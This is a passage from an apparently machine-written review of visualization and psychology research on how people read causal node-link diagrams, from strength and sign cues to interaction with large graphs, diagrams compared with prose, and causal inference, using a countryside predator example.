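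Comparing strengths across a whole diagram is harder still. Neuroscientists do this to see how the connections in a brain have changed after an injury. In *Weighted Graph Comparison Techniques for Brain Connectivity Analysis*, Alper, Bach and colleagues (2013) showed 11 people two versions of a graph in one display, either a node-link diagram or a matrix. The node-link diagram drew the versions as parallel green and red edges, with darkness showing weight. The matrix used the inner and outer parts of each cell. The graphs had 40 or 80 nodes and either 5% or 10% of the possible edges, and people had 30 seconds for each question.

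| Task | Correct, matrix | Correct, node-link | Seconds, matrix | Seconds, node-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did one node's edges get stronger or weaker overall? | 96% | 85% | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| How many shared neighbours did two nodes keep? | 90% | 71% | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| Which region changed most? | 80% | 52% | 9.1 | 11.1 |

Matrices were more accurate on all three tasks. Accuracy with node-link diagrams fell by about 25% from the smaller graphs to the larger ones, but hardly changed with matrices. The comparison puts node-link diagrams at somewhat of a disadvantage, because drawing each edge twice adds clutter that a diagram of a single system would not have. The tasks also didn't involve following a long path, which is where matrices are weakest. But a matrix seems clearly better for finding which influences changed.

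### Showing that an influence suppresses

Sign should be easier to show than strength because it has only two values. But the experiments above did not test sign, so the choice between colour, dashes, end marks and labels rests on indirect evidence.

Colour takes no extra space, and readers can see it anywhere along the edge. Blue and orange are safer than the obvious green for promoting and red for suppressing, because about 8% of men of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green. Alper, Guo and Bae and their colleagues each tested only people with normal colour vision, so their experiments can't guide this choice.

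Using colour can also conflict with using darkness to show strength. Colour-blind readers can often distinguish two colours if one is darker. But if darkness shows strength, the darker colour will look stronger, so the designer has to make the two colours equally dark, and colour-blind readers can no longer use darkness to tell them apart. Showing strength by width avoids this problem.

Dashed lines work in black and white, but readers may take them to mean uncertainty. *Sketchiness as a Visual Variable to Depict Qualitative Uncertainty*, from the research group Aviz, lists dashing among the cues that designers commonly use for uncertainty. A reader used to this convention might think a dashed edge from eagles to foxes means that eagles *may* affect foxes. Gaps are also hard to see on a very short edge.

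Suppressing edges can end in a different mark instead of an arrowhead, usually a short bar, as in biological pathway diagrams. The mark shows both direction and sign, but it needs as much room as an arrowhead, and when marks overlap at a busy node, the reader can lose both. Plus and minus labels are the hardest to misunderstand, but in a crowded drawing readers may not be able to tell which line a label belongs to.

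It seems sensible to use colour together with either end marks or labels. Combining cues did not help people read direction in a 2009 study, but here the second cue is for readers who can't distinguish the colours.

### Multiplying signs along a path

Suppose that foxes in the countryside also eat partridges. Trapping suppresses foxes with a weight of −0.8, and foxes suppress partridges with a weight of −0.6. If the influences are linear, the effect of trapping on partridges is:

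(−0.8) × (−0.6) = +0.48

More trapping means more partridges even though both edges on the path are suppressing, because the second reverses the effect of the first. In general, a path with an even number of suppressing edges promotes its final effect, and a path with an odd number suppresses it. If partridges eat beetles, trapping reduces the number of beetles, because that path has three suppressing edges.

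Readers don't need the weights for this, but they do need to get every sign right, or make an even number of mistakes. If the chance of misreading a sign is *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the right direction after *n* edges is:

(1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ) ÷ 2

A reader who has a 5% chance of misreading each sign will get the path's overall sign right 83% of the time over four edges and 67% over ten. On very long paths, accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing.

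Renaming a node can remove some of these reversals. If "foxes" becomes "scarcity of foxes", every edge that touches the node changes sign, so trapping promotes scarcity of foxes, which promotes partridges. However, the new name is awkward, and edges that were positive, such as the one from rabbits, become negative.

Now suppose that the traps also catch partridges, which adds a direct edge from trapping to partridges with a weight of −0.6. The two routes compete:

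0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12

On balance, trapping now reduces the number of partridges. Renaming the nodes cannot make all three edges positive, because changing the sign of a node never changes whether two routes agree. The reader has to compare the strengths of the two routes.

Imprecise cues do the most harm here. Suppose the diagram shows strength by line width in five steps, from 0.2 to 1.0. A reader who sees the direct edge as one step too thin will take its weight to be −0.4 instead of −0.6. The total becomes 0.48 − 0.4 = +0.08, so trapping appears to help partridges. Reading the edge from foxes to partridges as one step too thick also makes the total positive. Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues would have counted either misreading as correct.

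### When there isn't room for everything

People do much worse when they have to read several things from the same edge. In an experiment by Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues, participants got direction, strength and certainty all right 79% of the time with arrows and two printed numbers. This fell to about 63% when width and darkness replaced the numbers, and to 47% with tapering, hue and gaps, even though answers one level off still counted as correct. Sign should be easier to read than five levels of certainty, so people may read a causal diagram somewhat more accurately than these figures suggest.

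Some cues interfere with each other. When Guo and colleagues used clearly distinct levels, people read width about 22 percentage points more accurately when it was paired with lightness than with blur, probably because a blurred line has no definite boundary to measure. Lightness worked well with width but poorly with hue. Tapering and width should also interfere, since both depend on thickness, and Holten and colleagues advised against combining them. But in Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues' small graph, people read strength from width almost as accurately on tapered edges as on arrows (74% and 77% correct to within one level). The advice may still be right for dense graphs, which leave less room for thick lines.

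In *Factors Influencing Visual Comparison of Colored Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Graniczkowska, Pelchmann and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot differences between pairs of loop-free directed graphs under time pressure. The colouring of individual nodes and edges significantly affected which differences they detected. Colouring edges by sign may therefore also steer readers towards some parts of the diagram and away from others.

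If a diagram can't show direction, sign and strength together, it should usually omit strength. An edge with the wrong direction or sign is false, whereas an edge with no strength is only less informative. Omitting strength may even prevent some mistakes. *Understanding Indirect Causal Relationships in Node-Link Graphs* (Bae, Helldin and Riveiro, 2017) found that high strength values may influence which node people pick as the root cause. A compromise is to show strength with two or three line widths rather than five.

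A diagram's layout can sometimes show direction in place of arrowheads. If the designer of a layered drawing tells readers that influences run down the page, only the few that run up need arrowheads. The edges themselves still have to show sign, which matters in any diagram that includes suppression, such as an attribution graph.

Strength can be left out except where routes compete, because there the reader needs it to tell whether trapping helps or harms partridges. Printing numbers on just those three edges would take little room. Better still, the designer could print the total, −0.12, beside the diagram, which would spare readers the arithmetic.

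## Does interaction make larger graphs usable?

Interaction can make a graph of hundreds or even thousands of nodes usable when the reader's question concerns only a few of them. The program picks out the relevant part, so the reader only has to read a small diagram. Interaction probably helps much less when the answer depends on many parts at once, because the reader sees them one after another and has to combine them from memory.

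The thresholds from the 2020 experiment apply to still pictures that people searched by eye. The table lists the main ways designers change that task. One of them, bundling, also works in print.

| Technique | What the program does | How the reader's task changes |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Marks a chosen node's neighbours, or everything within a few steps | The reader looks for marked nodes instead of following lines |
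| Filtering | Hides nodes or edges below some threshold | There is less to search, but something important may be missing |
| Search and expansion | Starts from one node and adds others on request | The reader has to decide where to look next |
| Collapsing | Replaces a group of nodes with a single node | The reader follows fewer connections, but they are vaguer |
| Zooming | Enlarges one area | Details are easier to see, but the surroundings may disappear |
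| Bundling | Merges edges that run close together | The main flows stand out, but single edges are hard to follow |

Filtering out weak edges can make a causal diagram misleading, because many weak influences can add up to a strong one. Suppose trapping directly reduces the number of partridges, with a weight of −0.6, but the traps also catch 20 kinds of minor predator. Each kind adds a route of two edges, both weighted −0.2, so each route contributes +0.04 and all 20 contribute +0.8. The total effect is +0.2, so trapping helps partridges. If the program hides every edge weaker than 0.3, only the direct edge is left, and trapping appears to harm them.

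### Highlighting

*Motion to Support Rapid Interactive Queries on Node-link Diagrams* (Ware and Bobrow, 2004) describes a program that makes part of a diagram move. When the reader selects a node, the program makes every node within a set number of steps wobble. In the countryside diagram, selecting foxes with a limit of one step would make rabbits, eagles and trapping wobble, and a second step would add grass. In three experiments, people answered faster and made fewer errors with moving highlights than with static ones.

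Their follow-up, *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams* (2005), is more useful here because it also tested diagrams without highlighting. Ware and Bobrow note that a typical printed diagram has fewer than 30 nodes, and they designed their technique for up to a few thousand. With highlighting, people could quickly answer questions about nodes a few links apart even in the largest diagrams, but without it they made many errors even in the smallest. This time static highlights worked as well as moving ones, so the type of highlight probably matters less than having one.

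Showing the relevant part of a graph first can also help. In *Ephemeral Paths* (Dawson, McGrenere and colleagues, 2011), 32 people traced paths in graphs where the relevant part appeared immediately and the rest faded in gradually. Combining this with ordinary highlighting always worked at least as well as highlighting alone. But a program has to predict which part is relevant, and the researchers urge others to test what happens when the prediction is wrong.

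Highlighting by distance stops being useful after a few steps in a dense graph. If every node has eight neighbours, up to 64 other nodes lie within two steps and up to 456 within three, which may be the whole graph. For a causal question, highlighting only the nodes on routes from the cause to the effect would make more sense.

### Starting from one node

Someone who wants to know about one node may not need to see the whole graph. Van Ham and Perer's *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009) gives the example of a fraud analyst investigating a single bank account. It proposes that the reader search for a starting node, see a small set of relevant nodes around it, and click to add more.

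The program chooses the nodes by giving each one an interest score:

interest = general importance + match with the search + closeness to the starting node

The program begins with the starting node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring neighbour of the nodes it already has, until it reaches a size limit. This rule can miss a high-scoring node that is reachable only through a low-scoring one. Suppose the starting node A has two neighbours, B with a score of 1 and C with a score of 2, and B leads to D, which has a score of 10. With a limit of three nodes, the program would take A, C and B, and never reach D. Van Ham and Perer therefore let each node inherit a fraction of its best neighbour's score. If the fraction is a half, B rises to 5 and the program takes A, B and D.

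Van Ham and Perer tried this on a graph of American court decisions, with over 300,000 cases and 3.3 million citations. In one example, a lawyer searches for "religion" and "discrimination" and starts from a 1980 case about a fired employee. Showing every case within two citations of that one would take 2,345 nodes and 2,847 edges. The program's much smaller selection included an important Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination that the starting case didn't cite directly and that didn't match the search terms. In another example, van Ham and Perer could still pick out distinct groups of rulings about the American flag when the program showed just 25 cases.

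These examples show that the method can reduce an enormous graph to a manageable diagram, but not how often it produces the right one. Van Ham and Perer, who are not lawyers, made up the scenarios themselves and call the evidence anecdotal. They also found that heavily cited cases on legal procedure often took up space but were of little interest.

The evidence is better for TreePlus, a related program that opens a graph node by node as a tree and shows the remaining connections on request. *TreePlus* reports a controlled study in which 28 people did six tasks with both the program and a traditional graph interface. The advantage of TreePlus generally grew as the graphs became denser. Participants also felt more confident in their answers with TreePlus, but this doesn't show that they found everything relevant.

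### Zooming in without losing the surroundings

Zooming can take away information that the reader still needs. Schaffer, Zuo and colleagues (1993) measured the effect of this loss in *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks*, using a simulated telephone network of 154 nodes in 39 clusters, some nested inside others. Twenty people had to find a broken line and reroute the connection around it. In the full-zoom version, opening a cluster filled the screen with its contents. In the "fisheye" version, the cluster grew while everything around it shrank but stayed visible. Each person used both versions, on two similar tasks.

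| | Fisheye | Full zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 102 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Clusters opened | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Failed repairs | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The differences in time and clusters opened were significant, but the difference in failed repairs was not. People found the break equally well with both versions because the diagram always marked the cluster that contained it. They had more trouble with rerouting, which required knowing how nearby clusters were connected. With full zoom, they lost track of where they were and forgot which nodes they had already examined. Some gave up on a local repair and built a completely different route from the top.

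This is good evidence for keeping the surroundings visible, but it doesn't show that a fisheye view works at any size. Schaffer and colleagues thought their 154 nodes were already close to the most they could usefully show at once. Two participants preferred full zoom because the fisheye view was too cluttered.

### Drawing groups and collapsing them

A designer can draw a boundary round related nodes without hiding any of them. In *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams*, Saket, Simonetto and colleagues (2014) tested whether such boundaries make a graph harder to read. They divided 36 students into three groups. One group saw only nodes, another saw nodes and edges, and the third saw nodes and edges with the clusters drawn as coloured regions, like countries on a map. The graphs had 50, 100 or 200 nodes and one, two or four edges per node. The students could zoom and pan, and they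 answered multiple-choice questions.

Students answered questions about groups faster and more accurately when the groups were drawn as regions, taking 10.8 seconds on average compared with 13.4 when they saw only nodes and edges. Most of the advantage came from one question, which asked for the neighbours of a group and defined neighbours as groups that share a boundary. An advantage on that question is expected, because the regions show the boundaries.

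The regions did no measurable harm to other tasks. On questions about connections, such as finding a shortest path or a node's neighbours, students were right 83% of the time with regions and 80% without. Saket and colleagues write that the regions made people significantly faster at these questions, but their reported averages are 24.3 seconds with regions and 23.8 without, so it is safer to assume no difference. An earlier study by Jianu and colleagues found that drawn groups made such questions harder than simply colouring the nodes. Saket and colleagues attribute that result to group labels that covered parts of the graph and to groups that were split into separate pieces. Drawing groups therefore seems to do little harm to other tasks if each group forms one region and nothing covers the edges.

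Dense graphs were still harder to read, even with regions. When the number of edges per node rose from one to four, accuracy on questions about connections fell from 85% to 80% with regions and from 86% to 76% without them. These scores are much higher than those for large graphs in the 2020 experiment, probably because they average a shortest-path question with two easier ones.

Collapsing a group into one node removes more clutter, but it can show a causal path that does not exist. Suppose that eagles also eat snakes, and that a program merges foxes and eagles into "predators". Trapping affects only foxes, and foxes affect neither eagles nor snakes, so trapping has no effect on snakes. But in the collapsed graph, trapping suppresses predators and predators suppress snakes, so trapping seems to help snakes. A program could warn the reader by marking collapsed nodes in which an incoming arrow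 has no path to an outgoing one.

### Bundles and false links

Edge bundling bends edges that run in similar directions so that they share part of their route and separate near their ends. This makes the main flows in a crowded drawing much easier to see, but readers can no longer tell which line entering a bundle matches which line leaving it.

Suppose a program bundles the edge from rain to grass with the edge from trapping to foxes. A reader who follows the line from rain into the bundle could end up at either grass or foxes. The drawing appears to show four connections, but the ones from rain to foxes and from trapping to grass don't exist. Bundling ten edges that all have different starts and ends produces 100 apparent connections, of which 10 are real.

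Bundling can also make random data look organised. *Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) tested three common bundling programs on 1,000 randomly placed nodes joined in 500 separate pairs. All three produced what looked like major flows.

The researchers' own method bundles a long edge only if a path of other edges joins the same two nodes without too long a detour, so two unconnected edges never end up in the same bundle. But in a causal diagram, the method can merge influences that the reader needs to compare. In the countryside example, it could bend the direct edge from rabbits to foxes to follow the route through eagles, even though the direct influence is positive and the route through eagles is negative.

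Edge compression is stricter, merging edges only when every node in one set connects to every node in another, so every connection the drawing shows is real. Five causes that all influence the same four effects have 20 edges between them, but a "confluent" drawing can show these as nine lines that meet at a junction. A "power graph" can put each set in a box and draw a single edge between the boxes. As a power graph, the earlier layered diagram of 17 nodes and 42 edges would need only six edges. It would still have 243 paths, though, and one line cannot show nine different weights or a mixture of signs. Many graphs have few groups that connect this completely, so confluent drawings of them stay cluttered.

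*A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling* (Wallinger and Kobourov, 2026) reviewed 102 papers on bundling to see which tasks researchers associate with it. Of the 49 papers that discussed tasks, 31 mentioned finding the main groups of connections, but none mentioned describing a single edge in detail or comparing two edges. Wallinger and Kobourov conclude that bundling helps with overview and hinders work on individual edges. However, they counted what researchers wrote about rather than measuring how well readers did, and they note that experiments with readers are still rare. Only eight papers discussed whether a particular bundle was real or an artefact of the method, a worrying gap for anyone who might interpret a bundle as a cause.

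BioFabric, released in 2012, avoids hairballs without merging anything. It draws every node as a horizontal line and every edge as a vertical line between two of them, with a small square at each end. Each edge has its own column, so edges never hide one another, but the drawing gets wider with every edge. At four pixels per column, 1,000 edges take up 4,000 pixels, about twice the width of an ordinary screen. To follow a path, the reader moves along a node's line to find the next edge, up or down that edge to another node, and then along that node's line, which is less direct than following arrows.

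### The trouble with partial views

Most of these techniques show readers less of the graph, as did most of the surveyed experiments with more than 500 nodes. A reader who opens one neighbourhood at a time has to remember the others, as Schaffer and colleagues' participants found with full zoom. Even Dawson's students, who could see their whole graph, kept forgetting which routes they had rejected.

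Readers may also never open the part of the graph that matters. Suppose a program shows only the two highest-scoring neighbours of rabbits, grass and foxes. The reader sees that rabbits feed foxes and concludes that more rabbits mean more foxes. This is wrong if the eagles are the fierce ones from the earlier example. But the explanation is plausible and nothing on the screen indicates that anything is missing, so the reader has little reason to keep clicking.

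The evidence that people would stop there is only indirect. Some people in Huang's eye-tracking study missed the shortest route even though it was visible, so a complete drawing doesn't prevent this mistake either. A partial view makes the mistake harder to notice, because readers can't come across a route that isn't shown.

Defenders of interaction can reply that a complete drawing doesn't help if nobody can read it. A reader is unlikely to find the edge from eagles to foxes in a dense tangle, even though it is drawn. Interaction may partly explain why Okoe and colleagues' participants coped with graphs of around 300 nodes. A good interface can also show that some nodes are hidden. Van Ham and Perer's program prints the number of neighbours beside each node, draws fading edges towards hidden neighbours, and highlights the few directions it rates most promising. But those ratings depend on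 the same interest score used to select the visible nodes, so an important cause with a low score may stay hidden.

A program that has the weights can also list every route from rabbits to foxes, which people are bad at, and compare the visible effect with the total. With the milder eagles, the visible route contributes +0.6 but the total is +0.4, so the reader knows that hidden routes contribute −0.2. Hidden routes of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel out and leave no gap, so the program should also report how many routes it has hidden and how strong the strongest one is.

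None of the user studies here tested whether such warnings work. Their participants looked for connections, groups or a way around a broken line, and did not have to predict the effect of an intervention. A direct test would ask people to make that prediction from a causal graph of a few hundred nodes, with one strong opposing route just outside the initial view, and count how many find the route before they answer.

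## When does a diagram explain a mechanism better than prose?

A diagram tends to explain a mechanism better than prose when readers have to combine several facts about the same part and already know what the arrows mean. Prose is better for conditions, exceptions and anything hard to draw. Beginners usually do best with both, if the words are close to the parts they describe.

### The same information, but more searching

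The countryside diagram contains the same information as six sentences, such as "Eagles reduce the number of foxes." Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations "informationally equivalent" if a reader could work out everything in either one from the other. They are "computationally equivalent" only if every inference that is quick and easy with one is also quick and easy with the other. A diagram and a text can easily be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

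Their first example is a physics problem. A weight hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end of the rope helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C holds up the rest of the second weight. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing and have no friction. If nothing moves, how heavy is the second weight compared with the first?

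Everyone Larkin and Simon watched began by drawing a sketch. If the first weight is 1 unit, the solution is:

1. The first rope has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A.
2. Pulley A therefore pulls on its own rope with a force of 1 + 1 = 2.
3. That rope has a tension of 2 all along its length, including both sides of pulley C.
4. Pulley C therefore pulls up on the second weight with a force of 2 + 2 = 4.
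5. The first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 5 units.

The arithmetic is trivial, but finding the right facts in the text takes work. Larkin and Simon turned the problem into a list of 25 short statements and modelled a solver who searches the list in order. Their solution has seven steps, and the solver examined 138 items in all. The first step alone took 25, because the solver had to check the whole list to make sure that no other rope held up the first weight. With a diagram, the solver starts at the first weight and moves from each part to a neighbouring one, choosing between at most two at each step.

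The figure of 138 comes from a model, and a human reader might skip straight to the right sentence. Larkin and Simon also gave no comparable count for the diagram, because they assumed that moving to a neighbouring part takes almost no effort. But they argue convincingly that a diagram puts facts about the same part in the same place, while a text may scatter them.

A diagram can also show things that the text never mentions. In a second example, two lines cross a pair of parallel lines. A computer program had to add 78 items, such as angles and line segments, before it could apply the rules of geometry, which added only 10 more. A person who draws the lines can see the angles immediately.

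Causal diagrams keep some of these advantages. To find everything that directly affects foxes, a reader has to check all six sentences in a list, since any of them might mention foxes, but can look at just one node in the diagram. The difference would be much larger with 200 sentences. However, the pulley diagram was easy to search because each part had few neighbours. In a hairball, the reader has to search through edges instead of sentences. A dot also looks nothing like grass, so it needs a label, whereas a drawing of a pulley may not. Nodes drawn close together may be unrelated, whereas neighbouring parts of a pulley system touch.

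### Parts, steps and arrows

Experiments suggest that illustrations help people understand a machine only when they show both its parts and what those parts do. Mayer and Gallini (1990), in *When Is an Illustration Worth Ten Thousand Words?*, had students read about brakes, pumps or generators in three experiments. Some students saw no illustrations, some saw labelled parts, some saw labelled actions, and some saw parts and actions together, with the device in its "on" and "off" states. Only the last kind consistently improved students' recall of the explanation and ability to solve new problems, and it mainly helped those who knew little about the subject.

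Mayer (1997), in *Multimedia Learning*, reviewed these three experiments and two similar ones. When asked questions such as how to make a pump more reliable, students who had seen text with illustrations typically gave 65% more good answers than students who had seen only text. That is a large effect, but all five experiments came from Mayer's own laboratory. Where possible, Mayer also compared only students with little prior knowledge and good spatial ability, the group that benefited most, so most readers would probably gain less.

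The illustrations of actions also had arrows and extra text, so the experiments can't show which of these helped. *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams* (Heiser and Tversky, 2006) tested arrows separately. In the study, 67 students described a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system. With arrows, students made an average of 2.24 statements about how the device worked and 0.52 about its structure. Without arrows, the averages were 1.26 and 1.65. These differences are about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

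In a second experiment, 196 other students drew a diagram from a written description. Of those who read about how the device worked, 67% added arrows, compared with 16% of those who read about its structure. People take arrows to mean that something happens. But the researchers counted the kinds of statements students made, not how many were correct. They also note that an arrow can stand for movement, sequence, force or cause. A beginner could easily read the arrow from rabbits to foxes as "rabbits eat foxes".

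An earlier experiment did test understanding. In *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems* (Heiser and Tversky, 2002), 147 students studied a brake or a pump in one of four forms and then judged whether 16 statements were true. Eight of the statements were about how the device worked, and a student who guessed would get four of those wrong on average.

| What students studied | Average errors on how it worked |
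|---|---|
| Text about the structure | 3.0 |
| Diagram without arrows | 1.87 |
| Diagram with arrows | 1.75 |
| Text about how it worked | 1.71 |

The diagrams worked much better than text that described only the mechanism's structure, but no better than text that explained how it worked. Arrows made little difference to the average, even though they had strongly affected what people wrote.

### Readers who need the words

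The averages combine readers who performed very differently. Heiser and Tversky split students into halves by their self-rated mechanical ability and knowledge of the device. After studying a diagram, the upper half averaged 1.1 errors on how the device worked, while the lower half averaged 3.0, which is close to chance. The lower half matched the upper half only after reading the text about how the device worked. This fits Larkin and Simon's warning that diagrams are useful only to people who know how to draw inferences from them.

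*Comprehension Processes in Mechanical Reasoning* (Carpenter and Just, 1989) summarises eye-tracking studies in which people read about 80 words of text beside a diagram of a pulley system. Readers with high mechanical ability understood most of the system after one sentence and a look at the diagram. Readers with low ability relied on the text to tell them where to look. When the researchers put the sentences in a confusing order, high-ability readers reread the text and looked at the diagram slightly more. Low-ability readers looked at the diagram even less, and did particularly badly on the test afterwards.

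People can learn a machine's layout from a diagram but may also need words to understand how it moves. According to Heiser and Tversky, Hegarty and Just found in 1993 that people could learn how a pulley system was arranged from either a text or a diagram, but needed both to understand how it worked. *Individual Differences in Interacting with Hypermedia Manuals* (Hegarty, 2003) reports later experiments in which diagrams alone, animated or not, often left students with misconceptions. Adding words helped by directing attention to the important parts, guiding students as they imagined the movement, and describing things a picture can't show, such as forces.

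Hegarty found no sign that different formats suited people of different ability, which seems to conflict with Heiser and Tversky's 2002 result. This may be because Hegarty mostly compared kinds of diagram, with or without words, while Heiser and Tversky compared diagrams with text alone. Heiser and Tversky also relied on students' ratings of their own ability, so their result needs repeating with a proper test of ability.

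### Causal diagrams beside a text

Most causal diagrams show only causes and effects, not the physical shape of a device such as a brake or pump. McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning*, gave people a text about how space travel affects the body. Readers who also had a causal diagram understood the five causal sequences better, even when study time was the same, but remembered the main ideas no better. In a second experiment, people who studied only the diagram did about as well as those who studied only the text.

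In *Text, images and diagrams as information providers*, Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert (2017) asked 91 secondary school pupils to recall the steps of each causal sequence in a Dutch version of these materials, and got a different result.

| What pupils studied | Study time | Steps recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 4 minutes | 52% |
| Text and diagram | 8 minutes | 39% |
| Text only | 8 minutes | 34% |
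| Text and pictures | 8 minutes | 33% |

The pupils who saw only the diagram did best and took half the time. But the comparison favours the diagram, which contained only what was on the test, while the text had over a thousand words and many other details. A short written summary might have worked equally well.

Two other experiments support this suspicion. In *The use of adjunct displays to facilitate comprehension of causal relationships*, McCrudden, Schraw and Lehman (2009) had people read a text and then study a causal diagram, study a list, or reread the text. People learned more about the causal sequences from the diagram or the list than from rereading. This counts against the idea that a diagram helps only by repeating the text, although Ortegren, Serra and England have argued that this is sometimes true, according to the Psychonomic Society's *A picture is worth a thousand words*.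 But the result also suggests that much of the benefit comes from spelling out the steps, with or without a picture.

Diagrams don't always improve learning. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Prangsma and colleagues taught 104 pupils about the fall of the Roman Empire. Pupils filled in missing words in plain text, in a causal diagram, beside drawings, or in a combination of diagram and drawings. They learned about the same amount with each format.

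A list may do well in such experiments because the mechanisms are simple. The space travel diagram had five sequences that all started from the lack of gravity, so it was almost a list already. Larkin and Simon's argument implies that a diagram should have a greater advantage when several routes meet at the same node, as they do at foxes, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Are visual programming languages easier?

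The experiments on visual programming languages reviewed by Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams* don't support the claim that diagrams are generally easier than text. In these languages, the program itself is a diagram. Green, Petre and Bellamy found that people took twice as long to answer questions about programs in LabVIEW, which resemble circuit diagrams, as about equivalent text. Moher and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of Petri net, a type of node-link diagram used for processes. Two did worse than text, and the third did not differ significantly from it.

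Diagrams did better on narrower tasks. Scanlan found that students understood conditional rules ("if this, do that") faster and more accurately from flowcharts than from structured text. Curtis and colleagues tested nine formats on professional programmers and found that branching layouts helped when the task depended on the order in which a program's steps run. For most tasks, though, a plain sequence of statements in a restricted vocabulary did as well or better, and ordinary prose usually did worst. A well-organised list may therefore work better than a diagram, even where the diagram works better than a paragraph.

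The strongest result in favour of a visual language comes from Pandey and Burnett. People solved 73% of matrix problems correctly with the visual language Forms/3, compared with 53% and 40% with two textual languages. But the languages differ in many ways, so the pictures may not be the reason people did better with Forms/3.

Some texts also suit one kind of question better than another. Readers can easily find the action in a rule that begins with the conditions, and the conditions in a rule that begins with the action. A list of influences sorted by cause would help a reader find what trapping affects, but not what affects foxes. Readers can answer both questions from a diagram, because they can follow an arrow in either direction. This is useful when the writer doesn't know what readers will ask.

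Training may explain part of the poor result for LabVIEW. Green and Petre noticed that experienced electronics designers used the grouping of parts on the page, while LabVIEW programmers seemed unaware of it.

### Keeping words and parts together

When a diagram is combined with text, readers have to look back and forth between them, which psychologists call split attention. A reader who comes to "the inlet valve closes" must remember the sentence while looking for the valve, and the search uses some of the working memory needed to understand what the valve does.

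Mayer reviewed ten experiments that presented the same words and pictures either together or apart, for instance on different pages. Students typically produced over 50% more good solutions to new problems when the words and pictures were together. It therefore helps to put each label on or beside its part, and each sentence of explanation next to the step it describes. In the countryside diagram, this means writing "foxes" in the box instead of "5" with a key underneath.

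This becomes difficult in a large diagram, which has no room for sentences and sometimes not even for names. If 300 nodes were numbered and listed in a key, the reader would have to look away from the diagram at almost every step. Dividing the explanation into short passages, each beside a small diagram of only the nodes it mentions, would probably work better. The reader would have to connect the pieces but would spend less time searching for nodes.

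### Choosing a form

A diagram is most likely to explain a mechanism better than prose when the mechanism branches and rejoins, when readers will ask different questions about it, and when they know the diagram's conventions. For a single chain of causes, a numbered list may be just as good and takes less effort to make.

Words are better for saying how causes combine, as in "Eagles take fox cubs only when rabbits are scarce." They can also explain why one thing affects another, which an arrow doesn't show.

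A sentence may be enough when the reader has just one question. In the earlier example of competing routes, trapping removed foxes that ate partridges but also caught partridges directly. Someone who wants to know the overall effect needs only the sentence "Trapping slightly reduces the number of partridges, because the traps catch more of them than they save from foxes." But someone who also wants to know how rabbits affect partridges will need another sentence or the diagram.

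## Do readers draw correct causal conclusions from a diagram?

Most people can read the arrows in a small causal diagram, but many draw wrong conclusions from them, sometimes even when the diagram has only three nodes. On familiar subjects such as diet and retirement savings, people have made worse decisions with a diagram than with no extra information.

*Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality* (Mason, 2013) tested people with a diagram of six lettered nodes and ten arrows. The 46 people who saw it averaged 0.86 out of 1 for naming a node's causes, 0.89 for naming its effects and 0.84 for listing the paths between two nodes. But they averaged only 0.29 when they had to explain why two nodes were correlated. A complete answer had four parts, including other nodes that affected both. The question didn't ask for every explanation, so the low score may only mean that people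 gave one good explanation, which would have scored 0.25, and stopped.

### What the arrows let a reader infer

In a hypothetical diagram with four nodes, rabbits attract foxes and eagles, and both predators kill lambs. This diagram leaves out the earlier arrow from eagles to foxes. In this example, rabbits are plentiful in half of all valleys. A valley with plentiful rabbits has a 50% chance of having foxes and, independently, a 50% chance of having eagles. If rabbits are scarce, each chance is 10%. A farmer loses a lamb whenever the valley has at least one predator.

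| What the reader knows about a valley | Chance of eagles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| It has foxes | 43% |
| Rabbits are plentiful | 50% |
| Rabbits are plentiful and it has foxes | 50% |
| Rabbits are plentiful and a lamb is missing | 67% |
| Rabbits are plentiful, a lamb is missing and it has foxes | 50% |
| Somebody has released foxes there | 30% |

Rabbits are a common cause of foxes and eagles. Foxes are evidence that rabbits are plentiful, which makes eagles more likely. But if the reader already knows that rabbits are plentiful, the foxes add no information about eagles. Statisticians say that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

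Knowing the middle variable of a chain also makes the two ends independent. Rabbits affect lambs only through foxes and eagles, so a reader who knows which of these predators are present learns nothing more about the lambs from the number of rabbits. The reader has to know about both predators because each is in the middle of a separate chain.

A missing lamb is a common effect of foxes and eagles, so the rule is reversed. Among valleys with plentiful rabbits, the two predators are unrelated until the reader learns that a lamb is missing. The loss makes eagles more likely, and finding foxes then makes eagles less likely again, because foxes are enough to explain the loss. This pattern, called explaining away, depends on how the causes combine, which the arrows don't show. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) point out in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that if an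 effect needs both causes, finding one can make the other more likely.

After an intervention, the reader again ignores the arrows into the node that was set. If somebody releases foxes, their presence is therefore not a sign of plentiful rabbits, and the chance of eagles stays at 30%. Removing all foxes would cut the chance of losing a lamb from 47% to 30%. But someone who looked only at valleys that happen to have no foxes would expect a 24% chance, because those valleys tend to have fewer rabbits and therefore fewer eagles.

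A test without such interventions can miss a serious misreading. Suppose a diagram shows only the chain from rabbits to foxes to lambs. A reader who reverses the first arrow will think foxes are a common cause of rabbits and lambs. Both diagrams allow the same correlations, so the reader could answer every question about observations correctly and still be wrong about what releasing rabbits would do.

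### Errors with three nodes

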